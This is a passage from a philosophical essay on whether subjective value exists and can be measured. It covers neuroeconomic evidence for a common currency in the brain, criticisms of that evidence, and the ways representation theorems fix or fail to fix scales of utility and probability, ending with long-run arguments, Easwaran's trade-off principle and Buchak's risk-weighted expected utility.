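The participants varied widely in patience. By the formula, $40 in thirty days was worth about $39 now to the most patient participant (k = 0.0005), about $31 to one near the median, and about $9 to the most impulsive (k = 0.1189). If brain activity followed the amount of money or the length of the delay, it should have responded to this offer in the same way in all three people.

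Activity in three areas followed each person's own subjective values: the ventral striatum (deep in the brain), the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the posterior cingulate cortex (further back). In most of the relevant parts of these areas, subjective value predicted activity better than the sum, the delay or the participant's choice did. It also did better overall than values calculated with the same discount rate, k, for everyone. Kable and Glimcher concluded that they had "unambiguous evidence" of an explicit representation of subjective value in the brain.

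The experiment shows that the signal is personal. But the immediate reward was always $20, so the analysis couldn't show whether the signal tracked the value of the delayed sum or the difference between the two values. Under the common-currency hypothesis, the brain values each option before comparing them, whereas a difference in value results from the comparison.

### What 206 studies have in common

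Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but many other laboratories have run similar experiments. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined the results of 206 imaging studies, which had 3,857 participants in total. Imaging studies report where in the brain they found the strongest effects, so Bartra and colleagues could test whether these locations clustered more than chance would predict.

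Of the 200 studies that reported activity rising with value, 72.5 per cent found the increase in the striatum and 56 per cent found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Of the 77 that reported activity falling with value, 28.6 per cent found the decrease in the striatum and 15.6 per cent found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These percentages measure how consistently studies report an effect in the same place, not how strong the effect is.

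The decreases matter because an area might respond to an outcome's importance rather than its value, so that its activity rises for large losses as well as large gains. An experiment that offers only gains can't distinguish the two. The anterior insula, a fold in the side of the brain, seems to respond to importance, since studies often reported both increases and decreases there. Studies mostly reported increases in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum. These two areas responded to money and to rewards such as juice, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome.

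This is good evidence that the same areas respond to the value of many things, but it does not show that they represent value on a common scale, because one area could contain separate cells for money and for food. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) makes this point, and says the evidence is stronger where researchers have used patterns of activity to predict people's preferences across categories of goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which is critical of the hypothesis, also describes a study in which activity in part of the prefrontal area tracked the rate at which people would exchange money for the sight of attractive faces.

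Bartra and colleagues also left out studies of physical pain and of drugs, because both have large literatures of their own. Their result therefore doesn't establish a currency that covers everything a person cares about, since that would have to include relief from pain. In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) worry that pooling such varied tasks may distort the list of brain areas, and they restrict their own analysis to studies that used one kind of auction to find out what people would pay.

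### Whether the signal causes the choice

A signal could track value without influencing choice. Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested for such an influence in 2020 by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while they chose. A weak current biased their choices in a predictable direction, and a stronger one made them more erratic. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) takes the stimulation experiments to show that the offer values encoded in this area are causally linked to choices.

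The bias is more informative than the disruption. A strong current might make choices erratic by disturbing attention or memory, whether or not the brain computes values. If the current raised one offer's value, we should expect a predictable shift towards that offer. This shift isn't conclusive evidence, because the current might instead have drawn the animal's attention to the offer, which can also make an animal choose it more often.

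If the orbitofrontal cortex computes the values behind choices, disabling it should impair choice. Experiments that damaged or inactivated it have given conflicting results, according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023). *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports one of the negative findings. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the area for simple choices between things whose values they have already experienced. They describe an alternative view, that the area represents the structure of a task or environment, which the animal can use to predict many things, including value. The negative findings count against one location for the signal, but they don't refute the common-currency hypothesis, because other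 areas also track value.

### Values that come from choices

These experiments all compare neural activity with values that the researchers worked out mostly from behaviour. They counted the monkeys' choices between juices, fitted k to people's choices about money, or, like Bartra and colleagues, treated one outcome as more valuable than another if participants would choose it. So neural activity that matches "value" matches a summary of choices. Anything that affects choice, such as attention or a habit of pressing the left button, will also be correlated with that summary.

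Hayden and Niv argue that this problem is insurmountable. Suppose we found neurons whose firing perfectly matched value as inferred from preferences. To show that they encode value and not just preference, we would need a case in which value and preference differ and the firing matches value. But we have no measure of value apart from preference, so we could never recognise such a case. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no outside frame of reference.

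How serious this is depends on what subjective value is supposed to be. Constructivists need not worry, since they think there is nothing behind the preferences for the neurons to track. Realists need evidence of value that is independent of choice, and they have some. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to the smell of a particular juice, and respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of it. We have good reason to think that a full animal wants the juice less even before we watch it choose. But this supports only the claim that the juice's value has fallen, and doesn't measure by how much.

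It is also difficult to measure how much more one offer is valued than another. Kable and Glimcher's participants faced no gambles, so their choices revealed only a ranking, like those of Pareto's shopper. To turn the ranking into a scale, the experimenters assumed that value rises in proportion to money. They point out that their curves would still reflect subjective value if this assumption were false. They are right, but the brain activity would then have matched the amount of immediate money each offer was worth to the participant, which would not show that a $40 offer has twice the value of a $20 one.

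Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If two pictures each promise a monkey 0.1 ml of juice, the neurons should respond to the new combination of both pictures as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had tried this. The test would rule out cells that only recognise particular pictures, but not cells that track the quantity of juice. It would be better to combine two *different* juices and check whether the neurons respond as they do to a third thing the monkey likes as much as both together.

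### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv propose that brains usually choose without computing values of this kind, though they allow that a brain can compute them when it has to. Nobody needs to work out the value of an orange and a car to choose between them, because a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go wants the car. People also use shortcuts for harder choices. Someone looking for a flat may choose one without giving any an overall score, by comparing the rents first, taking the cheapest if the difference is large, and looking at the neighbourhoods only if it isn't.

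An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner could start with random tendencies to take each action, then strengthen its tendency to take any action that turns out better than expected and weaken its tendency to take any that turns out worse. Its tendencies may end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. No other action yields more juice, but these tendencies don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

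In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although an option that sometimes wins is clearly worth more than one that sometimes loses. Hayden and Niv say that value learning can't explain this, and that people had learned which option to favour in each pair. But people would make the same mistake if they had learned each option's value relative to the average of its pair, so the experiment is clearer evidence against values on a fixed scale than against values in general.

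### Decision by sampling

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling in 2006, and Hayden and Niv cite it as one of the theories that do without computing value. It assumes that people can tell which of two amounts is larger, and can keep count, but have no stored scale of value. To judge an amount, a person compares it with a few others she remembers or can see. How good it seems depends on the share of them that it beats.

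Suppose the sums that come to Anna's mind are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 35, 60 and 150 euros. A prize of €10 beats five of the ten, €40 beats eight and €70 beats nine. Going from €10 to €40 therefore raises the prize's rank by three places, while going from €40 to €70 raises it by only one. Anna's value for money would appear to an observer to flatten out, as Bernoulli's curve does, because her sample contains many small sums and few large ones, as most people's experience does. If she had been thinking of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 euros, the three prizes would beat one, four and seven of them, and each step would raise the rank by three places.

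The theory explains why risk-averse choices are common without assuming that anyone has a utility function. Unlike a fixed scale, it also predicts that people's apparent values will change with what they have recently seen. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, classes the theory as a real alternative to the common currency, because a rank indicates which option is better but not by how much.

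The theory less clearly avoids a common scale when options differ in several ways. If one job has better pay and another a shorter journey, Anna can count how many comparisons each job wins across both features. That total puts pay and travel on one scale. The scale is temporary and built from simple comparisons, so the theory is more convincing in doing without a lasting scale than in doing without numbers.

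### Signals that rescale

The neurons may also lack a fixed scale. In an experiment that Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz published in 1999, cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. However, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found cells whose response to an option did not depend on the alternative. In the Harvard Gazette's illustration, such a cell responds in the same way to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster.

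Cells that ignore the other offer can still adjust to the range of values on offer over a longer period. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that the firing rate of offer value cells rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. Suppose a cell can raise its firing rate by at most 20 spikes per second. If offers range from 0 to 2 units in one session, an offer worth 1 raises the rate by 10. If they range from 0 to 10 in the next session, the same offer raises it by only 2, and an increase of 10 now corresponds to an offer worth 5.

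An interval scale has no natural unit, but a choice requires the same unit for both options, so changes in the unit between sessions could distort choices. If grape offers range from 0 to 2 and apple offers from 0 to 10, then a grape offer worth 1 and an apple offer worth 5 each add 10 spikes, and an animal that compared only spikes would be indifferent between them. In the 2017 experiments, changing the range did not alter the monkeys' preferences. The rest of the circuit must therefore correct for the adjustment.

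If the circuit corrects for the range of recent offers, the brain can still compare options on a stable scale, but we can't read that scale from the firing of the cells that made the hypothesis famous. To convert spikes into value, we need to know both the range and how the circuit corrects for it. So far, the evidence that it corrects at all is that the monkey's choices stay the same when the range changes. When a signal depends on the alternatives, Hayden and Niv prefer the simpler interpretation that it encodes preference after the options have been compared.

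### Sripada's reply

In March 2026 Chandra Sripada, a psychiatrist and philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in reply to Hayden and Niv that the methods they call value-free still use value at another stage. The learner that ended with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 needed a measure of reward that could combine food, safety and anything else it was after, to find out which actions turned out better. A person who uses a shortcut to choose a flat also has to choose the shortcut. Sripada cites experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which a model that learns the value of each strategy, counting its accuracy and the time it takes, predicted people's choice of strategy better than simpler models did.

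The reply about learning is strong but limited. It even suggests that reward is a better candidate for v(x) than the signal before a choice, since reward belongs to the outcome, while that signal is supposed to measure the *expected* value of an option. But Hayden and Niv had already observed that some learning methods need only evaluate options relative to the others at hand, and these evaluations don't have to be consistent from one situation to another. Sripada also concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose directly on the basis of the options' value.

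Sripada's other main reply concerns inconsistent choices. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Then a third candidate, S, who is very similar to A, applies. In experiments of this kind, S takes most of its support from A, so the split might become 50 per cent for B and 25 per cent each for A and S. No fixed set of values seems to explain why B has overtaken A. Sripada answers that people build up values over time as their attention moves between features. When they focus on how hard the candidates work, only B gains, and when they focus on personality, A and S share the gains.

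Sripada therefore distinguishes a common currency in the brain, which generates preferences, from the utility of the representation theorems, which only reflects consistent preferences. People who choose inconsistently don't have utility in the second sense, but their brains could still use a common currency. He accepts that the evidence is contested, and that his view would be false wherever people turned out to rely on ranks or fixed rules instead.

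His distinction makes the common currency easier to defend, but also less useful to decision theory. A value that the brain assembles during the choice can change when S applies, much as the better-paid army post changed the choiceworthiness of the original one in Wedgwood's example. The expected-value rule can't use a value that can change in this way. So even if Sripada is right that people choose by comparing quantities in the brain, those quantities might not be the ones whose expectation a rational agent is supposed to maximise.

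## Whether preferences alone fix the scale

If the brain has no stable scale of value, an agent's preferences between gambles may still supply one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that these preferences fix her utility function, except for its zero and unit, provided that the function must rank gambles by their expected utility. If values and probabilities can combine in some other way, very different numbers fit the same preferences.

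### Two scales for three holidays

The traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Suppose we instead give the three cities the values 1, 8 and 16, and score each gamble by the geometric mean of its values, weighted by their probabilities. To calculate this, raise each value to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

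G = w(x₁)^p₁ × w(x₂)^p₂ × … × w(xₙ)^pₙ

The 3/4 chance of Cardiff scores 16^0.75 × 1^0.25 = 8, which is the value of Bangkok, so she should be indifferent under this rule too.

| Option | Expected utility (0, 0.75, 1) | Geometric mean (1, 8, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok for certain | 0.75 | 8 |
| 75% Cardiff, 25% Amsterdam | 0.75 | 8 |
| 70% Cardiff, 30% Amsterdam | 0.70 | 6.96 |
| 60% Bangkok, 20% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 0.65 | 6.06 |
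| 50% Cardiff, 50% Amsterdam | 0.50 | 4 |
| 50% Bangkok, 50% Amsterdam | 0.375 | 2.83 |

The two columns rank the options in the same order, and they would do so for any other gamble on these cities. Each new value is 16 raised to the power of the old utility. Multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents, so the geometric mean of the new values is 16 raised to the power of the expected utility, and it rises exactly when the expected utility does.

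But the scales differ in how much better they rate one city than another. On the first, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff. On the second, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is smaller, at 7 compared with 8. We cannot tell which scale is right from any choice between gambles.

Bernoulli's rule has the same ambiguity. The woman with 100 ducats is indifferent between keeping them and taking an even chance of ending with 200 or 50. Perhaps each extra ducat is worth less to her than the one before, and she judges the gamble by the average value of its outcomes to her. Or every ducat may be worth the same to her, and she uses the geometric mean because she is cautious.

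The expectation rule has one advantage over the geometric mean, which is that it doesn't need a scale with a real zero. If we add ten to each of the values 1, 8 and 16, the geometric mean for the 3/4 chance of Cardiff is about 21 and Bangkok is worth only 18, so the traveller is no longer indifferent. Needing a real zero counts against the geometric mean if value has no natural zero, but a hedonist thinks it has one.

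### Whether utilities measure welfare

Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades because a defence of utilitarianism depends on it. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should rank gambles. He assumed that each person's preferences and the social ranking satisfy expected utility theory. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and prefers one of them if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that society ranks gambles by the sum of individual utilities, measured in suitable units. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, which says that the best state of affairs is the one with the largest total welfare.

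Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities and doesn't show that utility is welfare. Suppose two travellers have the same utilities as before, and their units count equally. One policy sends both to Bangkok, and another sends one to Cardiff and the other to Amsterdam. Total utility is 1.5 under the first policy and 1 under the second, so Harsanyi's ranking favours the first. But if a traveller's welfare is really 8 in Bangkok, and 1 and 16 in the other two cities, total welfare is 16 under the first policy and 17 under the second, so a utilitarian should favour the second. Harsanyi's ranking would then depend on the product of the two people's welfare, 64 against 16, which gives weight to equality in a way that utilitarianism doesn't.

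Harsanyi never really answered this. He accused Sen of accepting the utilitarian formula while refusing to call it utilitarian, which he described as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen said that his own welfare numbers came from introspection, and presumed that Harsanyi's did too. In his later work, Harsanyi defines a person's utility as the degree to which her informed preferences are satisfied, meaning the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This definition doesn't settle the dispute either, because the dispute is over how to measure that degree.

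John Weymark formalised Sen's objection, and it became the usual view. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept the objection without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to reply. Weymark (2005) considered two replies in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He conceded that one, from Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denied that it gives a compelling reason to treat differences in utility as meaningful. The other, from Broome alone, turned out to need facts about strength of preference as well as the theory's axioms.

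Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen had asked anything definite. She imagines a team moving cubic packages through doorways. Someone asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone knows what it means for one cube to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similar before the 1940s. People could agree about which lives were better without having settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another.

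If she is right, Harsanyi was free to settle it by using the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, as long as he said so. Writers on relativity do the same when they decide whether "mass" will mean rest mass or relativistic mass, because what Newtonians called mass turned out to be two quantities. Carnap would have called this an explication. Greaves quotes a similar comparison by von Neumann and Morgenstern with temperature, where numbers once showed only which things were hotter and came to show more as thermometry developed.

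This is a good defence against critics who only have a vague sense that welfare comes in amounts. It works less well against a utilitarian who has already said what the amounts are. Edgeworth measured pleasure in just-perceivable steps, which didn't depend on gambles, so he could sensibly ask whether a person's utilities match her pleasures. The same distinction applies to subjective value. We may choose the expectation scale for convenience if "value" is only a loose word for what people prefer, but if it refers to a feeling or a strength of desire with its own size, we have to find out whether that scale is correct.

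### Values that vary with the state of the world

We can fit the same preferences by combining values with a geometric mean instead of an expectation. We can also keep the expectation and let the value of an outcome depend on what else is true.

Suppose Anna chooses between acts that send her to different cities depending on whether it rains at home. Savage's method gives rain a probability of 1/2 and gives the cities the usual utilities. We can change the probability of rain to 1/3, and of dry weather to 2/3, if we multiply all the values by 1.5 when it rains and by 0.75 when it is dry. For an act that gives x if it rains and y if it doesn't,

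½·u(x) + ½·u(y) = ⅓·1.5·u(x) + ⅔·0.75·u(y)

Every act keeps its old score, so Anna's preferences stay the same. She may think rain is as likely as not, or she may think it fairly unlikely but care twice as much where she goes if it rains. Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026) shows that almost any other probabilities could also fit her preferences, as long as they don't rule out a state she considers possible.

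Savage required the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever happens. Anna does, since she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least in any weather. But she would still meet this requirement if the differences in value between the cities were larger in some weather than in others. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only if we assume that these differences are the same in all weather.

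Anna's outcomes are badly described. If the weather at home affects how much she cares about Cardiff, "Cardiff while it rains at home" and "Cardiff while it is dry at home" are different outcomes. But separating them makes Savage's problem worse. To find out whether she thinks rain more likely than heads, he has to offer her the *same* prize on each, and if every outcome includes the weather at home, no prize can be the same in both kinds of weather.

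### Changing values and beliefs together

In Jeffrey's theory, Anna can compare Cardiff in the rain with Cardiff in the dry directly, because she ranks propositions, including propositions about the weather. But her preferences then fix less of the scale. Even if we keep Jeffrey's rule for averaging, we can change her values and probabilities together and still represent the same preferences.

Broome sets out the result, which Ethan Bolker proved. Give a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of zero, as Jeffrey did. Then choose any number c for which 1 + c·V(A) is positive for every proposition A, and replace the old numbers with

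P′(A) = P(A)·(1 + c·V(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + c·V(A))

The new numbers represent the same preferences. Suppose Anna is waiting to hear about a job and c is 0.05.

| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a permanent post | 0.25 | 10 | 0.375 | 6.7 |
| She gets a temporary post | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| She gets no post | 0.25 | −10 | 0.125 | −20 |

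The ranking of less specific propositions also stays the same. "Permanent or temporary" falls from 3.3 to 2.9, "permanent or none" stays at 0, and "temporary or none" falls from −3.3 to −4. But the step from no post to a temporary one is now three times the step from a temporary post to a permanent one, whereas before the two were equal.

This particular change is legitimate only if every possibility, however specific, has a value above −20 for Anna, because 1 + c·V is zero or less when V is −20 or lower. If her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c can only be zero, so her preferences fix her probabilities, and fix her values apart from the unit. Broome points out that nobody has explained intuitively what makes someone's preferences unlimited in this way. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, but Broome finds it opaque.

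Bolker and Jeffrey say this freedom arises because their theory leaves out artificial gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern can ask Anna about gambles that offer a permanent post with any probability they like, and her answers help to fix the scale. Without those gambles, we could still narrow down the scale by asking her whether she thinks a permanent post and no post are equally likely. If she does, the new numbers in the table are wrong. But her answer would be evidence about her beliefs, not another preference.

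### When two descriptions fit one mind

These examples could involve several rival accounts of the agent's mind, or one account written in several ways. Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in connection with belief. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that someone whose preferences fit the theory can always be described as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1. For a fair coin, heads and tails then each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, but certainty gets 10. If we score each act by adding up b·u − u instead of p·u, every score is multiplied by nine and the ranking doesn't change.

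Zynda concluded that being describable as having probabilities isn't the same as having them. Someone who wants to use the theorems to show that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability has three options. She can say that degrees of belief aren't real, say that only their qualitative features are real, or find some further reason, such as simplicity, to think the usual description is the true one.

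Alan Hájek replied in 2008 that Zynda's numbers aren't probabilities. Elliott thinks this misses the point unless only one set of numbers can be correct. We usually represent length with numbers that add when two rods are laid end to end, but we could instead give a rod of m metres the number 10^m. Rods of one and two metres would then get 10 and 100, and the combined rod would get 10 × 100 = 1,000, the number for three metres. This would change nothing about the rods or how their lengths combine. We would only have to rewrite the laws of physics that mention length. An unstretched spring, for example, would have an extension of 1 instead of 0, so the usual formula would wrongly assign it a force.

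Elliott therefore proposes a test for whether two decision theories describe the same psychology. In simple cases, the test has three parts:

- A fixed, reversible rule translates each number in one theory into a number in the other. If the rule turns a belief of 0.5 into 5.5, it must do so wherever 0.5 occurs.
- In both theories, any permitted set of beliefs can go with any permitted set of values. This preserves the idea that beliefs and values are separate causes of preference.
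- The translated beliefs and values always produce the same preferences as the originals.

Zynda's numbers pass, and so does a version in which each probability p becomes 10^p and the agent multiplies instead of adding. Anna's weather-dependent values fail because no fixed rule translates them. Bangkok's 0.75 has to become 1.125 if it rains and about 0.56 if it doesn't. So on Elliott's view, two people who always choose alike have different minds if one gives rain a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3 but cares more about her holidays when it rains.

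This seems right. The second person would be more surprised by rain, and she would give a different answer if we asked her how likely it was. Elliott also avoids a conclusion that people often draw from Zynda's argument, that only the *order* of a person's degrees of belief can be real because the order is all the descriptions have in common. A three-metre rod really is as long as a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod together, even though the multiplying scale for length represents this by multiplication and metres represent it by addition.

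Elliott's examples change the numbers for beliefs, and none of them changes the scale for value while holding beliefs fixed. But his definition allows this, and the test can be extended to the holidays. The rule that turns u into 16^u is fixed and reversible, and it gives every utility function a counterpart. Whatever the probabilities, the geometric mean of the new values produces the same preferences as the expected utility of the old ones. The holidays therefore pass the test, and 0, 0.75, 1 and 1, 8, 16 describe the same traveller as far as beliefs, values and preferences between gambles are concerned.

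On a scale that works by multiplying, the size of a step is a ratio, so we shouldn't compare the differences, 7 and 8. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings and going from 8 to 16 takes one, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the other. The two scales seemed to conflict because we read the second as if it worked like the first.

Sen's objection partly survives this. Suppose the traveller also feels, when she isn't thinking about risk, that Cardiff is a slightly bigger improvement on Bangkok than Bangkok is on Amsterdam. We could then use 1, 8 and 16 to measure that feeling, with the differences representing the sizes of the improvements. Someone with this feeling who takes geometric means differs from someone who feels that the first step is three times the second and takes averages. The extended test treats them alike only because it is limited to their beliefs,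 values and preferences between gambles. If the theory also includes judgements about the size of improvements, any translation has to preserve those too.

### What constructivists and realists can conclude

A constructivist holds that all sets of numbers that fit an agent's preferences are equally good, and that expectation is only the most convenient rule for combining them. This is reasonable for value, but the same reasoning applies to belief. A constructivist about both has to accept that there is no fact about whether Anna thinks rain is as likely as dry weather or only half as likely. That is much harder to believe, because people have opinions about the weather even when they are not choosing a holiday.

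A realist can say that one description is true and that we can't tell which from preferences. She doesn't have to claim that one set of numbers is correct, any more than someone who believes in length has to prefer metres to inches. But she does have to explain what makes one step in value larger than another. If the size of a step is just its effect on choices between gambles, her view is again close to constructivism. If it is something more, such as a difference in pleasure or in strength of desire, she needs a way to measure it without gambles and an argument that a rational person should average it.

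## Whether rational agents must maximise its expectation

A constructivist doesn't need a separate argument for maximising expected utility, because on that view utilities are just the numbers whose expectation a consistent person maximises. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes this link between utility and expectation as a conceptual necessity, not a requirement on the agent.

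On a realist view, someone can be consistent and still break the rule of maximising expected subjective value. The cautious person who ranked gambles by the average of √g broke it if g is her subjective value, because the rule required her to rank them by the average of g.

Constructivists and realists also give different advice about mistakes. Buchak adapts an example from Savage, in which a man pays an extra $200 for a radio when buying a new car, but wouldn't pay $200 to add a radio to a car that came without one. A constructivist can tell him only that he must give up one of the two preferences. If he really desires the $200 more than the radio, a realist can add that the first preference doesn't fit his desires.

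So the realist has to explain why a rational person should maximise expected value. When Anna knows what each option will bring, she takes the means to her ends by choosing the option whose outcome she wants most. When she doesn't know, it is an open question what taking the means to her ends requires, and the expected-value rule is one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* mentions the possibility that this answer is basic and needs no defence. People who want a defence have often appealed to what happens in the long run.

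### The long run

Suppose Anna can either take something worth 1 to her or toss a fair coin and get something worth 3 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The toss has an expected value of 1.5, but if she makes this choice only once, she has an even chance of regretting the toss. Now suppose she faces the same choice many times and the values add up.

| Rounds | Total from the sure option | Expected total from tossing | Chance that tossing leaves her worse off |
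|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | under 0.05% |

After 100 tosses, there is a 96 per cent chance that her average gain per round is between 1.2 and 1.8. This illustrates the weak law of large numbers. As the number of independent repetitions grows, the probability that the average gain falls within any chosen distance of the expected value approaches 1. The argument is that someone who regularly picks options with lower expected value will almost certainly end up worse off, so each of those choices was a mistake.

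This is good advice for a casino. If it charges more for a game than the game pays on average, it is almost certain to profit over many rounds, as long as it doesn't run out of money first. But Anna will choose a career or a husband only once or a few times, with different options each time. The argument also requires the rounds to be independent, whereas a patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to be ill after the next. Finally, it requires values to add up across rounds, but if money matters less to the rich, winning a million ten times is worth less than ten times as much as winning it once.

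Easwaran raises a problem that remains even if Anna tosses the coin a hundred times. A good series of choices can contain bad ones, so showing that the series is good doesn't show that each toss is. The series is also a gamble, since she could get nothing, whereas taking the sure option a hundred times guarantees her 100. If she cares only about the worst that could happen, she should take the sure option every time, however many choices she faces.

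We can't answer her by saying that she should prefer whichever series will probably do better. Consider a bet that gains 1 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses 10,000. Its expected value is about −9, but someone who takes it a hundred times has a 90 per cent chance of coming out ahead. We can't condemn this series and still recommend the coin tosses unless we weigh the size of each result by its probability, which is the rule we were trying to justify.

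### Taking expectation as basic

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, distinguishes two ways to hold that rational agents maximise expected value. "Primitive expectationalism" starts with amounts of value that don't depend on how anyone ranks gambles, and holds that people should maximise the expectation of those amounts. "Axiomatic expectationalism" starts with conditions on the ranking of gambles, and its amounts of value only represent that ranking. Long-run arguments would support the primitive view if they worked, and representation theorems support the axiomatic one.

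His example is a rescuer who cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more, and values every life equally. If the value of a rescue rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, then on the primitive view she must maximise the expected number saved. On the axiomatic view, she need only maximise the expectation of *some* quantity that increases with the number saved. Suppose she assigns 0 to saving nobody, 1 to saving ten people and 1.01 to saving a thousand. A 51 per cent chance of saving ten then has an expectation of 0.51, and a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand has an expectation of 0.505. She therefore prefers to try for the ten, without breaking any of the conditions.

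Tarsney accepts that ruling this out may be a job for ethics rather than decision theory, but he thinks a complete theory of choice should rule it out somewhere. The primitive view does rule it out, but it also requires her to give up the certainty of saving a thousand people for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two trillion future lives. Tarsney thinks taking that gamble should be optional.

As with Bernoulli's gamblers, the rescuer's preference could come from her values or from caution. The axiomatic view assigns her the same utilities in both cases, so it provides no way to judge whether such extreme caution is rational.

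### Building the rule from trade-offs

Easwaran tries to justify averaging without appealing to the long run or a representation theorem. He takes probabilities and values as given and asks which preferences they require. He starts with dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world. He then adds cases in which she should be indifferent, such as between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails, if the two are equally likely.

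In the most important of these cases, the trade-off, two options differ only in two equally probable sets of states. One option is better by some amount in the first set and worse by the same amount in the second. Easwaran's principle is that an agent should be indifferent between the two options.

Tossing Anna's coin yields 3 on heads and 0 on tails. If we move 1.5 from heads to tails, she gets 1.5 either way, and by the trade-off principle this is as good as the original toss. By dominance, it is also better than not tossing, which gives her 1 either way. So she should toss the coin, even if she will toss it only once.

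With some technical assumptions about probabilities, these principles yield every preference that the expected-value rule does for options whose outcomes have bounded value. They also yield some preferences that the rule doesn't. For example, the St Petersburg game could include a separate coin toss that adds 3 units of value on heads and subtracts 1 on tails. The expected value is infinite with or without the toss, so the expected-value rule can't rank the two games. But the principles let us move 2 units from heads to tails, which turns the toss into a sure gain of 1 and makes the game with the toss better.

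The argument has a clear advantage over the long-run one, because each step concerns a single choice. But a cautious person will reject the trade-off principle, because she thinks moving 1.5 from heads to tails *improves* the gamble by raising its worst outcome. Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted her, and suspects that a weaker trade-off principle would produce a theory for cautious people. He also has to assume that differences in value between outcomes exist before anyone ranks gambles, and leaves open what in the agent's psychology makes this true.

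### Weighing the chance of doing at least as well

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak worked out such a theory. An agent has values and probabilities as before, but also a risk function r, which determines how much weight a probability gets in her decisions. The function never decreases as the probability rises, and it is 0 for no chance and 1 for certainty.

List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. The gamble's risk-weighted value is

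v(x₁) + r(q₂)·(v(x₂) − v(x₁)) + … + r(qₙ)·(v(xₙ) − v(xₙ₋₁))

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r applied to her chance of getting at least that improvement. If r(q) = q, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², any chance between 0 and 1 counts for less than its size, and the agent is cautious. For Anna's coin, the chance of doing better than nothing is one half, so the toss is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and she should take the sure 1 instead.

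Buchak holds that the risk function r is up to the agent, just as the agent's values are. Some people care more about how well they will do at worst, others care more about how well they might do at best, and on her view the expected-value rule reflects only one of the permitted attitudes.

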